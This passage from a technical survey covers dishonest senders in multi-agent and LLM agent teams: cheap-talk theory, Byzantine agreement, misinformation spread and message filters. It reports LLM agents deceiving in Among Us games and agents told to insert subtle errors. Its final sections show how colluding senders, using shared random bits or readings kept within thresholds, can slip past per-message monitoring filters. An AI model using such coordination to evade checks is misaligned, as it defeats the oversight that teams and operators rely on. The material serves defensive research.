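The sender's total is the sum over both receivers. In private with Q, a believed truth earns v₁ or v₂ and a believed lie earns 0, so honesty is an equilibrium if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. With R, the same holds for w₁ and w₂. In public, one statement moves both receivers, so the conditions are

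v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

If the sender has no reason to lie to either receiver in private, it has none in public either. The reverse is false, as these illustrative payoffs show:

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Honest with Q alone | Honest with R alone | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | yes | no | yes |
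| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | no | no | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | yes | no | no |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | no | no | no |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate mutual discipline with a firm that wants bond-raters to believe its profits are high and its union to believe they are low. Neither audience can trust what the firm tells it privately, but a public statement to both can be credible because the firm's two incentives to mislead pull in opposite directions. In subversion, adding an audience can make the sender less honest. For example, a referee may write a frank letter in confidence but a less honest one if its subject will read it.

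Public talk therefore doesn't always produce more honesty, and results from richer models differ on how far its advantage extends. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three types of sender and finds cases, excluded by the original model, where private messages can inform the receivers but no public statement is credible. By contrast, in the model of collective decisions in *Going Public* (2026), any equilibrium outcome that a principal can achieve with private messages is also possible with public ones. The paper describes the choice as a trade-off between the flexibility of private messages and the credibility of public ones. In a laboratory experiment, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication with the first.

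All these models assume that receivers understand the sender's incentives and disregard a sender with a reason to lie. Learned receivers understand those incentives only if training teaches them to. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the team of agents kept acting on the newcomer's messages until it retrained.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

Farrell and Gibbons ask when a sender will choose to be honest. Computer scientists have asked what honest agents can guarantee when some senders may do anything. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, pose this as a story about generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. In the basic version, a commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

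- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

The generals send messages privately, and a traitor can put anything in them. With three generals and one traitor, no method works. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first must attack, because a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully reports an order to retreat. The first receives the same messages as before, so it must attack again. By the same argument, the second must obey its order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

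Lamport and colleagues show that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m traitors. The search team of five can therefore tolerate one traitor but not two, which would take seven robots. Allowing approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower this minimum.

With four generals, one traitor and private messages, the lieutenants can succeed by comparing the orders they received. The commander sends each lieutenant an order, each lieutenant forwards it to the other two, and all three follow the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have two copies of the true order and at most one false order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same set of orders and reach the same decision. This takes 9 messages. The full method for seven generals and two traitors takes 156, which is a lot for agents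 that are trying to save bandwidth.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. A lieutenant then can't misreport a signed order, and a commander who signs two contradictory orders leaves proof of having done so. These cryptographic signatures identify the sender, unlike TarMAC's, which only describe the intended receiver.

The method ensures that the loyal robots agree about what scout C reported, but not that the report is correct. If C tells everyone "east" when the fire is in the west, they will all agree that C said "east". The guarantee also assumes that agents exchange exact, comparable values. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that free-form language between AI agents falls outside the threat models of this classical work. For example, two honest language models may describe the same fact in different words, so counting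 identical messages isn't enough.

### What a true broadcast channel changes

A sender can equivocate, or tell different receivers different things, when one receiver doesn't hear what the sender tells another. In *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019) study networks in which every message an agent sends reaches all its neighbours identically. In such a network, if every agent can hear every other, a group needs only 2f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty, a result Khan et al. credit to Rabin and Ben-Or.

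| Faulty agents | Agents needed with separate links | Agents needed with true broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

The search team could now tolerate two faulty robots. The three-general puzzle becomes solvable because both lieutenants hear the commander's order themselves.

Khan and colleagues also work out what is necessary when agents hear only their neighbours. Each agent needs at least 2f neighbours, and the network must stay connected after losing any 3f/2 agents, rounded down. With separate links, it must stay connected after losing any 2f. A ring of five agents is enough to handle one fault. Suppose agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5, and agent 3 alters it. Agent 2 overhears the altered version and tells agent 1. Agent 1 can't be sure whether 2 or 3 is faulty, but if only one agent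 is faulty, it can trust the route through 5.

These results depend on the physical channel. If a real system delivers CommNet's or TarMAC's broadcasts as separate copies over separate links, a dishonest agent can change some of the copies. A shared radio channel makes this harder, provided every receiver gets the same transmission.

True broadcast doesn't stop a sender from telling everyone the same lie, and it helps the lie reach more agents. A single false broadcast from C reaches all four of its teammates, whereas a SCoUT agent can mislead only one recipient per step. But a broadcast lie also reaches any teammate who can contradict it. For example, scout A may be in the burning west room when C announces a fire in the east. If C had told only the firefighter, A wouldn't have heard the false report and couldn't have corrected it.

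Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, offer some evidence on how language models behave when they have to deceive in public. They ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members and the players then discuss suspects at a meeting. The impostors mostly hedged and rarely told outright lies. The paper calls this hedging "equivocation", meaning vagueness rather than telling different listeners different stories. The impostors became more deceptive under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. The players were copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

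### Errors and insights in dense and sparse networks

A false message can also spread through agents that believe it and pass it on. Removing links between agents leaves fewer routes for both false and correct information. Shen, Liu and colleagues measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using six copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to answer general-knowledge questions. They compared networks ranging from a chain to one in which every agent was linked to every other.

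The researchers took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. They then took 500 that the team had answered incorrectly and gave one agent the right answer. In each case, they measured how often the team's final answer flipped. Wrong answers had the most effect in the full network and up to 19% less in the chain. Right answers had the least effect in the chain and 10.5% more in the full network. The team was most accurate with a moderate number of links between agents.

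The measure probably understates the difference between dense and sparse networks, because it divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. If an agent's answer flipped the result equally often in both networks, the division alone would make the chain score about 1.8 times as high as the full network.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, explain the trade-off with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Suppose each agent has k neighbours, a believer exposes each neighbour to a false claim τ times on average before correction, and an exposure succeeds with probability q. Each believer then convinces about

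R = q · τ · k

others. The claim tends to die out if R is below 1 and to spread if it is above 1. Accuracy pulls in the other direction. If each agent is right 65% of the time, independently of the rest, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right at least 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. With q = 2/3, none does.

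The result depends on how a sender's influence changes as it gains neighbours. If each sender has a fixed total exposure b divided among its k neighbours, then τ = b/k, and R = q · b regardless of k. Extra links then don't affect whether a new error starts to spread, though in simulations with 32 agents they still affected how often it reached many of them. Averaging sets a similar limit. When k receivers each give a sender's message a weight of 1/k, the weights add up to 1 for any k. A forged signature lets a liar exceed this limit. If four receivers each give the liar 92% of the weight, its total is about 3.7.

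Niu, Shu and Zhao also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3. One agent made a false claim, and the researchers counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. On average, 0.67 did so when the agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. This is one third of the neighbours in every case, so the increase came entirely from reaching more agents. But the setup largely determined this result. Each agent saw a reliability figure for its own source and a figure of 0.80 for the false claim, and two of the six agents' own sources had figures below 0.80. The models followed the figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic, but provides little evidence of how readily models believe one another without such figures. In the 12 tasks where the claim could keep spreading, it eventually reached 20% of the other agents in the ring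 and 33% in both denser networks.

How far a false claim spreads depends on more than the number of links between agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in teams of language models and measured the average share of agents that ended up relying on it. The share was 100% in a star, where everything passes through one hub, 98% in a densely connected mesh and 92% in a layered chain. A star has as few links as a chain, but its hub passes an error to everyone. In all these networks, agents almost never abandoned the claim once they had accepted it. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reports significant harm from planted misinformation in chains, full networks and networks the agents designed themselves. Having fewer links may slow an error down, but it can still reach most of the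 team after enough rounds.

Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. Two existing methods for pruning links automatically did no better at balancing errors and insights than random networks of moderate density. To follow the suggestion, a designer must be able to tell which agents are accurate, and a dishonest agent has an incentive to appear accurate.

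## Filters that judge each message separately

If a designer can't tell in advance which agents are accurate, the receiver can check each message as it arrives. A filter gives every message a score, then drops, corrects or discounts the ones that look wrong. A per-message filter scores each message without looking at the others. For receiver j, the score of message i takes one of two forms:

sᵢ = f(mᵢ) or sᵢ = f(mᵢ, oⱼ, hⱼ)

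where oⱼ is the receiver's own observation and hⱼ is its memory of earlier ones. A joint filter instead computes each score from the whole set of messages, m₁ to mₙ.

A filter that takes in only the message must give identical messages identical scores. If honest scouts send +1 for "east" and −1 for "west", the filter can reject an exaggerated +6.36 from scout C. But C's false +1 is the same number as scout A's true +1, so training cannot teach the filter to tell them apart. A firefighter that also uses its own observations can reject "the fire is in the east" from any sender if it has just searched both east rooms and found no fire.

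### A learned attacker and a learned filter

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built a filter whose detector takes in only the message, along with an attacker to test it. The attacker takes over one agent's messages but leaves its movements alone, so the agent otherwise behaves normally. A neural network takes in the agent's history, the messages it has received and the honest message m it was about to send. The network outputs a disturbance δ, and the teammates receive m′ = m + δ or a weighted mix of m and δ. The attacker learns by trial and error to maximize

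−E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] − α · E[(m′ − m)²]

The first term rewards the attacker for the team's losses, and the second penalizes messages that differ greatly from honest ones. The attacker needs no access to its teammates' networks, unlike the self-interested newcomer that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained.

The filter handles messages before the team pools them:

1. A detector takes in one message and outputs the probability that it needs correcting. The filter draws a yes or no from this probability.
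2. If the answer is yes, a reconstructor takes in the same message and outputs an estimate of the original.

The researchers train the filter using the team's reward under attack. They also train the detector on the true label of every message, malicious or not, and the reconstructor to reproduce each message as it was before the attack. They train the reconstructor to leave honest messages unchanged as well, so that a false alarm does little harm.

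Reconstruction works only if the altered message still contains traces of the original. If an attacker always swaps "east" and "west" in C's messages, a network can learn to swap them back. But if the attacker sends "east" every time, C's observation is lost. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, consider reconstruction impractical because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't already know.

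Xue and colleagues first attacked CommNet, which averages messages, in a hunting task where three predators pursued six prey and each catch required at least two predators. Early in the attacker's training, when it added little more than random noise, the team's return barely changed. Once trained, the attacker cut the return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did. The filter restored the return to nearly its original level.

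They also attacked TarMAC, which uses attention to weight messages, in the traffic junction. The table shows success rates with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

| Version | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

On the easy junction, the filter recovered 9.2 of the 12.7 points lost to the attack. On the hard one, the intervals overlap too much to show whether the filter helped, or even whether the attack did any damage.

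Both parts of the filter seem to matter. Teams recovered poorly when the researchers replaced the detector with a random choice of agent, or the reconstructor with a generator of random messages. But random messages can themselves do harm, so deleting the flagged messages would have been a fairer test of whether reconstruction is worthwhile.

### When the attacker adapts

In these tests, the attacker stopped learning before the filter started learning. When Xue and colleagues instead froze the filter and retrained the attacker, CommNet's return fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two hunts. The filter still helped somewhat, since the attacker had done more damage without it.

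To prepare the filter for this, the researchers treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the team loses. The defender looks for the filter with the best worst case:

max over filters of (min over attackers of the team's expected return)

A single filter often has a weakness that a mix of filters can cover. Suppose the team's return depends on the pairing as follows:

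| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 38 |

Always using filter 1 guarantees the defender only 28, and always using filter 2 guarantees only 30. A defender that chooses randomly, with a 40% chance of filter 1 and a 60% chance of filter 2, averages 34 against either attacker.

The training method, ℜ-MACRL, builds up such a table. It measures the return for every pairing of filter and attacker found so far and calculates the best mix for each side. It then trains a new attacker against the mix of filters and a new filter against the mix of attackers, adds both to the table, and repeats.

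Game training raised the defender's expected return in all six tasks, but by only 2% to 11%. The largest gain was in the hunt with a penalty, where CommNet's return rose from 31.9 to 35.4. In the hard traffic junction, TarMAC's return rose from −9.80 to −9.33. The resulting mix protects only against attackers similar to those found during training.

The filter also restored coordination in two StarCraft II tasks where two of four agents sent malicious messages, though it took much longer to train. The researchers assumed the attackers did not cooperate with each other.

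### Checking a message against the receiver's own evidence

In active defence, a method from Yu and colleagues, the filter takes in one message, the receiver's current observation and a memory built from the receiver's past observations. It outputs a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for that message and never compares messages with each other.

In an ordinary network, a designer can't easily reduce the influence of one message, because the layers mix all the inputs. The researchers therefore have each message contribute a separate list of preferences, with one number per action:

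v = b(hⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · g(oⱼ, mᵢ)

Here b is the receiver's preferences before it considers any message, g is what message i adds to them, and wᵢ is that message's weight. A softmax turns the total v into action probabilities. Suppose the firefighter is undecided between east and west, and C's message adds 2 to "east". The probability that the firefighter goes east is 88% if the message has a weight of 1, but only 55% if the weight is 0.1. The researchers prove that lowering a message's weight always lowers the probability of the action that message recommends most.

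To train the filter, they replaced some messages with random ones and others with ones computed to discourage the best action. They labelled a message reliable if it gave the best action (the one the agent would most likely have chosen without interference) an above-average preference. The label therefore measures helpfulness rather than truth, so a corrupted message counts as reliable if it happens to favour the best action, while an honest but unhelpful message counts as unreliable. In the search-robot example, the filter could learn to give the defuser's copy of a true fire report a low weight. This doesn't harm the defuser, but because the weight mixes relevance with reliability, it can't serve as evidence that the sender lied.

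The tests used three search and collection tasks, each with five agents, and four kinds of attack that were not used to train the filter. Active defence performed best overall, ahead of TarMAC without protection, training under attack, and a method that votes over subsets of the messages. A version with a perfect classifier did better still, so the filter's mistakes caused some of the remaining damage. The attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, whoever sent it, so the results don't cover a single agent that lies persistently.

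Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter works less well when messages carry unique information. For example, a firefighter that has seen neither side of the building has no evidence against a false "east" message.

### Checking a message against what neighbours should see

Mitchell and colleagues use the other agents' reports as evidence. Their filter gives every message its own weight, but it calculates that weight from all the messages in range, so by the definition above it is a joint filter. It works because agents close to one another should see similar things:

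1. Each agent encodes its observation as a list of numbers, each with a margin of error, and sends both.
2. A Gaussian process describes how closely the encodings of honest agents should agree, given their relative positions. A Gaussian process is a model of the joint probability of values at different locations.
3. The receiver considers three explanations for each sender. It may be truthful, it may be describing a realistic scene unrelated to its surroundings, or it may be sending an encoding that no real scene would produce. With six agents and at most one liar, there are 13 combinations to compare.
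4. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each combination. Adding up the combinations in which a sender is truthful gives a confidence weight, which multiplies its message before pooling.

As a simplified example, suppose each encoding is one exact number with a standard deviation of 1, and the encodings of two nearby agents have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own number is +1, and the receiver starts out 90% confident in the sender. Its confidence rises to 97% if the sender also reports +1 and falls to 0.3% if the sender reports −1. But if the sender is so far away that its view is unrelated to the receiver's, confidence stays at 90% for either report. The filter is therefore least able to check reports from distant senders, which add the most new information.

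The researchers tested this with six agents that each saw a 9×9 patch of a 32×32 image and had to decide together whether the image showed an aeroplane or a car. They compared the Gaussian process with two true per-message filters. One rejected any message whose numbers were too large, and the other checked whether each message was plausible by itself. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy against the four types of adversary described earlier.

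| Filter | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Size limit | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | – |
| Plausibility of each message | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Gaussian process | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

All three filters stopped the naive adversary, which didn't expect a check. An adversary that kept its messages within the normal range defeated both per-message filters. The clearest comparison is between the plausibility filter and the Gaussian process, because both faced the same adversary, which the table lists as omniscient for the first and cautious for the second. Against it, accuracy was 54.0% with the plausibility filter, little better than guessing, and 73.5% with the Gaussian process. The per-message filters gave the faulty agent an average weight of about 0.95 because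 each of its messages looked ordinary.

The Gaussian process was much less effective against an adversary that knew exactly how it worked, removing only 15% of the extra loss the adversary caused. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can catch every adversary while leaving honest teams almost unaffected, because a capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They suggest judging a filter by the damage that the strongest undetected attack can do.

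The filter also needs a limit on how many liars to consider. In a team of eight with two cautious adversaries, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for only one and 74.8% when it allowed for two.

A second experiment used the coverage task again, in which a self-interested agent had learned to mislead its teammates. After 58 steps, an all-honest team had covered 71.9% of the area without the filter and 70.4% with it. A self-interested agent that didn't know about the filter reduced coverage to 44.5% with the filter off and 64.9% with it on. An agent trained against the filter reduced coverage to 56.5%, which is still more than the 45.9% that a team of honest agents covered without communicating.

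### Scores for language-model messages and their senders

In a team of language models, a filter can examine how a model processes a message. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention an incoming message received from each of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. They then trained six simple classifiers on these measurements to detect false claims, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. The system removes a message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold. Untrustworthy messages generally received more attention than sound ones, so here too the amount of attention a message receives is a poor measure of whether it can be trusted.

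This filter scores one message at a time, but it only partly fits the definition because the model reads the message in a context that can include earlier ones. The system also records each sender's violations and can restrict repeat offenders.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, rely entirely on the sender's record. After every question, each agent's credibility C changes according to

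Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ · (1 + η · k · r)

where r, from −1 to 1, is the reward for the team's final answer, k is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η is a learning rate. All agents start at 0.5. When agents answer separately, the researchers can calculate k as a Shapley value, the average change in reward from adding that agent's answer to every possible group of the others. When the agents talk to one another, a language model acts as a judge and estimates k from the conversation.

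In the main tests, three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On grade-school math problems, a coordinator that knew the credibility scores raised the accuracy of teams of Qwen2.5, a small open model, from 65% to 75.5%. But a plain majority vote did better on the same type of problem, even though most of the agents were adversarial. One reason is that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which suggests the attack was weak.

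The method also depends on how capable the judge is. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a smaller model reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems by 54%. On programming problems, GPT-4o mini often accepted code that didn't work. A single agent solved 32% of 50 sampled problems before any discussion, while teams using credibility scores solved 16% or 12%. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a judge strong enough to fix this might do better by answering the questions itself.

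An agent can also build up credibility with correct answers and then use it to mislead. Suppose η is 0.1 and the agent contributes a fifth of every answer. After 35 correct answers, its credibility has doubled from 0.5 to 1. If it then supplies a false answer entirely by itself, its credibility falls by only 10%.

### Reducing dependence on any one channel

Methods that identify malicious messages typically need extra stages of communication, which make training and use more demanding, according to *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026). In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) find the channels that a team relies on most and train the team to manage without them, rather than scoring messages. In one team using T2MAC, a method in which agents choose their partners link by link, 30% of the channels carried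 nearly 70% of the communication.

Their adversary decides at every step which channels to block. Its reward increases when the team does worse and when it blocks fewer channels, so it learns to find the critical ones. The researchers then retrain the team's communication with the adversary present. In StarCraft II, retraining left the average use of a T2MAC channel almost unchanged but reduced the standard deviation between channels from 14.0 to 9.0.

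They compared the retrained teams with teams that used the filter from Xue and colleagues. Both kinds of team faced an attacker that learned to send harmful messages. The table shows success rates for T2MAC.

| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, message filter | Attack, retrained team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 81.2% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 60.4% |
| Navigation | 87.4% | 30.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% |
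| Traffic junction | 91.7% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
| Predator-prey | 88.6% | 37.9% | 38.2% | 66.3% |

The filter added 0.3 to 9.7 points, and retraining added 24.6 to 32.6. The table has no error ranges, but the differences are large, and I2C, which chooses which teammates to ask, showed the same pattern. The filter may have helped so little because the attacker adapted to it. Without an attack, the filter slightly lowered the success rate in six of eight comparisons. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the filter altering correct messages.

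Retraining can spread a team's reliance across several channels only if more than one agent has the information. If only scout A has seen the fire, the firefighter can't learn about it through another channel.

### Where the labels come from

These methods need different things from their designers:

| Method | Signal | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and reconstructor | The message | Attacked messages, their labels and the originals |
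| Active defence | The message and the receiver's own evidence | Simulated attacks and a well-trained team |
| Gaussian process | Agreement between nearby reports | Honest observations with positions |
| Attention-based trust score | A language model's attention to the message | Labelled examples of each violation |
| Credibility score | The sender's past contributions | A dependable reward for every answer |
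| Retraining with blocked channels | The team's reliance on each channel | The team's reward |

In a simulator, researchers can easily label messages because they know which ones they altered. Similarly, He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 labelled messages, partly from existing collections and partly by having a language model write messages with a chosen flaw. A team in a burning building has no such labels. Even if it later discovers that C's report was wrong, it may not know whether C lied or had soot on its camera.

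Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlindGuard* that real attacks are also rare, disguised and constantly changing. They train a detector for language-model teams only on normal conversations, and create artificial attackers by converting some agents' responses into vectors and adding noise. This removes the need for labelled attacks, but it assumes that the designers have conversations they know to be clean and that malicious messages look unusual. True messages may also look unusual, such as a report of fire from a lone scout.

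A detector without labels still needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how common attacks are. He et al. choose the threshold that maximizes the share of violations caught minus the share of sound messages rejected. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If half of all messages are malicious, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only one message in a hundred is malicious, that share falls to about 8%.

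*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested label-free detection on simulated traffic lights that communicate with their neighbours. The detector looks for unusual patterns in each light's behaviour and in the probabilities that its communication links are open. In a network of 25 lights, one version ranked a faulty light above an honest one 75% of the time when the fault inverted its queue readings. In a network of 100, the same version did so 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The tests gave the detector the true proportion of faulty lights, which set how many lights it flagged. Cutting the links to flagged lights did not reliably improve traffic, and in one case made it significantly worse.

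## Why judging messages one at a time misses coordinated senders

Coordinated senders are two or more senders that choose their messages together to produce one effect on a receiver. A per-message filter can miss them completely, however well its designers train it. The argument has three steps:

1. A per-message filter scores each message by itself or against the receiver's own evidence. How often it flags a sender therefore depends only on how often that sender sends each possible message.
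2. Coordinated senders can keep these frequencies the same as those of honest senders and change only which messages occur together.
3. The filter then flags coordinated senders exactly as often as honest ones, so it can't tell them apart.

Statisticians call the frequencies of one sender's messages a marginal distribution, and the frequencies of whole combinations of messages a joint distribution. A filter f with threshold t flags sender i with probability

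P(f(mᵢ) > t)

which depends only on the marginal distribution of mᵢ. If an attack leaves every marginal distribution unchanged, the filter's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Senders find it harder to keep their message frequencies unchanged when the filter also uses the receiver's observations, because they must match honest behaviour in every situation the receiver can recognize. But if the receiver has no evidence of its own on the matter, its observations don't constrain the senders.

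A lone liar can also lie without changing how often it sends each message. If the fire is equally likely to be on either side, scout C can swap "east" and "west" and still send each half the time. But C has only one sender's influence, and its reports contradict those of honest scouts. Partners would add to its influence and confirm its reports.

### Two random bits

Suppose scouts A and B each send the firefighter one bit. The firefighter has learned to go east if the bits differ (their exclusive-or is 1) and west if they match (their exclusive-or is 0). When both scouts are honest, the exclusive-or gives the side the fire is on.

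Now suppose an attacker controls both scouts and wants to choose the direction, s, which is 1 for east and 0 for west. Before the mission, the scouts agree on a secret list of coin flips. In each search, A sends the next flip, x. B sends x if s is 0 and the opposite of x if s is 1. If the attacker picks each direction half the time, four cases are equally likely:

| Direction s | A's bit | B's bit | Probability |
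|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (west) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 (west) | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 (east) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 (east) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

An observer who sees neither bit has one bit of uncertainty about s. Whether A's bit is 0 or 1, s is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A's bit therefore provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about s, and the same is true of B's. Together, the two bits determine s, so they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

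The scouts control the firefighter completely, yet each sends 0 and 1 equally often, whichever way they direct the firefighter. A filter that examines only A's messages can't distinguish them from coin flips, however many it examines. The attack also requires coordination, because if A flips its own coin and B doesn't know the result, the exclusive-or is random whatever B sends.

A receiver can do better by comparing the bits. If the attacker always sends the firefighter west, the bits always match. With honest scouts they match only when the fire is in the west, so ten matches in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance. But comparing messages in pairs isn't always enough. Three scouts can send x, y and the exclusive-or of x, y and s, where x and y are separate coin flips. Any two of these bits look like independent coin flips, but a receiver with all three can recover s by taking their exclusive-or.

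### Ten speed sensors

The random bits are an extreme case, because neither has any effect alone. Coordination also helps senders whose messages each have a small effect. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, and ten sensors measure its speed with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. The receiver expects a speed near 50, so its filter rejects any reading more than two standard deviations away (below 46 or above 54) and averages the rest.

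An attacker controls four of the sensors and has them all report 53.8. Each reading is 1.9 standard deviations too high, so all four pass. An honest sensor reads 53.8 or more about 2.9% of the time, which makes a single such reading unremarkable. But the probability that at least four out of ten honest sensors do so in the same round is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.0287ᵏ · 0.9713¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000124, summed from k = 4 to 10

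where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors from ten. That is about once in 8,000 rounds. The filter misses this because it never counts the high readings. Yet when all ten sensors are honest, it rejects at least one reading in 37% of rounds.

The four false readings raise the expected average to about 51.5. A single false reading of 53.8 would raise the average by 0.4, which is less than the typical error of about 0.6 when all ten readings are honest.

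The filter still does some good, since it stops one sensor from reporting 500. In effect, it gives each sender a limited allowance for error, and coordinated senders can combine their allowances. If a share ε of the senders cooperate and each stays within c standard deviations σ, they can shift the average by up to

ε · c · σ

regardless of the number of senders. The typical error of an honest average, by contrast, shrinks as σ/√n. With 100 sensors, 40 of them false, the attacker can still shift the average by 1.6, although the typical honest error has fallen to 0.2. Adding sensors therefore doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of them.

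A filter that kept a record of each sensor would soon detect one that always read 53.8. The attacker can avoid detection by drawing one random error per round from the honest distribution and having all four sensors report 50 plus that error. Each sensor's record then looks exactly like an honest one. But all four read 53.8 or more in the same round once in every 35 rounds, compared with about once in 1.5 million if their errors were independent.

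### Messages with many numbers

Learned messages often contain dozens of numbers, which makes coordinated senders harder to detect. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that in such data it can be impossible to identify outliers individually, even when together they shift the average significantly.

Suppose a receiver collects 1,000 messages of 100 numbers each, and every number in an honest message varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An honest message is then about √100 = 10 from the centre, and nearly always between 8 and 12. If 100 of the messages are false and all are 10 from the centre in the same direction, a filter that checks only each message's distance from the centre accepts them all. Together they shift the average by 1, while the average of 1,000 honest messages would typically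 be off by about 0.3.

A per-message filter could catch these messages if it were given the direction to check, but the attacker can pick any direction. Comparing messages makes the pattern easy to see, because two honest messages are almost always nearly perpendicular, while the false ones all point the same way.

In general, if a fraction ε of the messages are false and each message contains d numbers, the false messages can shift the average by about ε√d without any one of them looking unusual. Some rules that use all the messages are vulnerable too. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, can have an error proportional to ε√d if the outliers all lie in one direction.

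### Whether softmax compares messages

One might object that attention already compares messages, since softmax divides by a total over all of them. But the ratio of any two weights is

αⱼᵢ / αⱼₖ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / exp(sⱼₖ) = exp(sⱼᵢ − sⱼₖ)

and in TarMAC each score depends only on the receiver's query and that message's own signature. Other messages can shrink both weights, but only by the same factor. If scout C's message scores 5 and A's scores 2, C gets about 20 times A's weight whether the other robots confirm A's report or contradict it.

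Coordinated senders can also get around a limit on scores. In the earlier four-message example, capping scores at 2 reduced C's share of the weight to 37%. If B joins C and also scores 2, they have 59% together. If B and C send +1 for "east" while A and the defuser send −1 for "west", the weighted sum is +0.19, and the firefighter goes east.

Although the weights don't depend on whether messages agree, the receiver's action can, because more network layers follow the pooling step. With equal weights, the average c of the two random bits is 0 or 1 if they match and ½ if they differ. A network that computes

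1 − |2c − 1|

recovers the exclusive-or. This ability is useful when the scouts are honest, but it is also what lets two dishonest scouts steer the firefighter.

In a second round of communication, TarMAC's agents compute new queries from the messages they received in the first, so the weight of A's second message can depend on what B sent earlier. The second round can therefore act as a joint filter, as defined above. But if every sender in training is honest, training does not reward the agents for distrusting suspicious combinations of messages.

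### Honest messages that are useful only together

A filter that judges messages separately can also discard honest ones. Suppose scout A reports that the fire is on the same side as a broken window, and scout B reports that the broken window is on the east side. Either message alone leaves the firefighter's chance of picking the right room at 1/4, but together they raise it to 1/2. A filter that scores each message by how much it improves that chance on its own gives both a zero and drops them.

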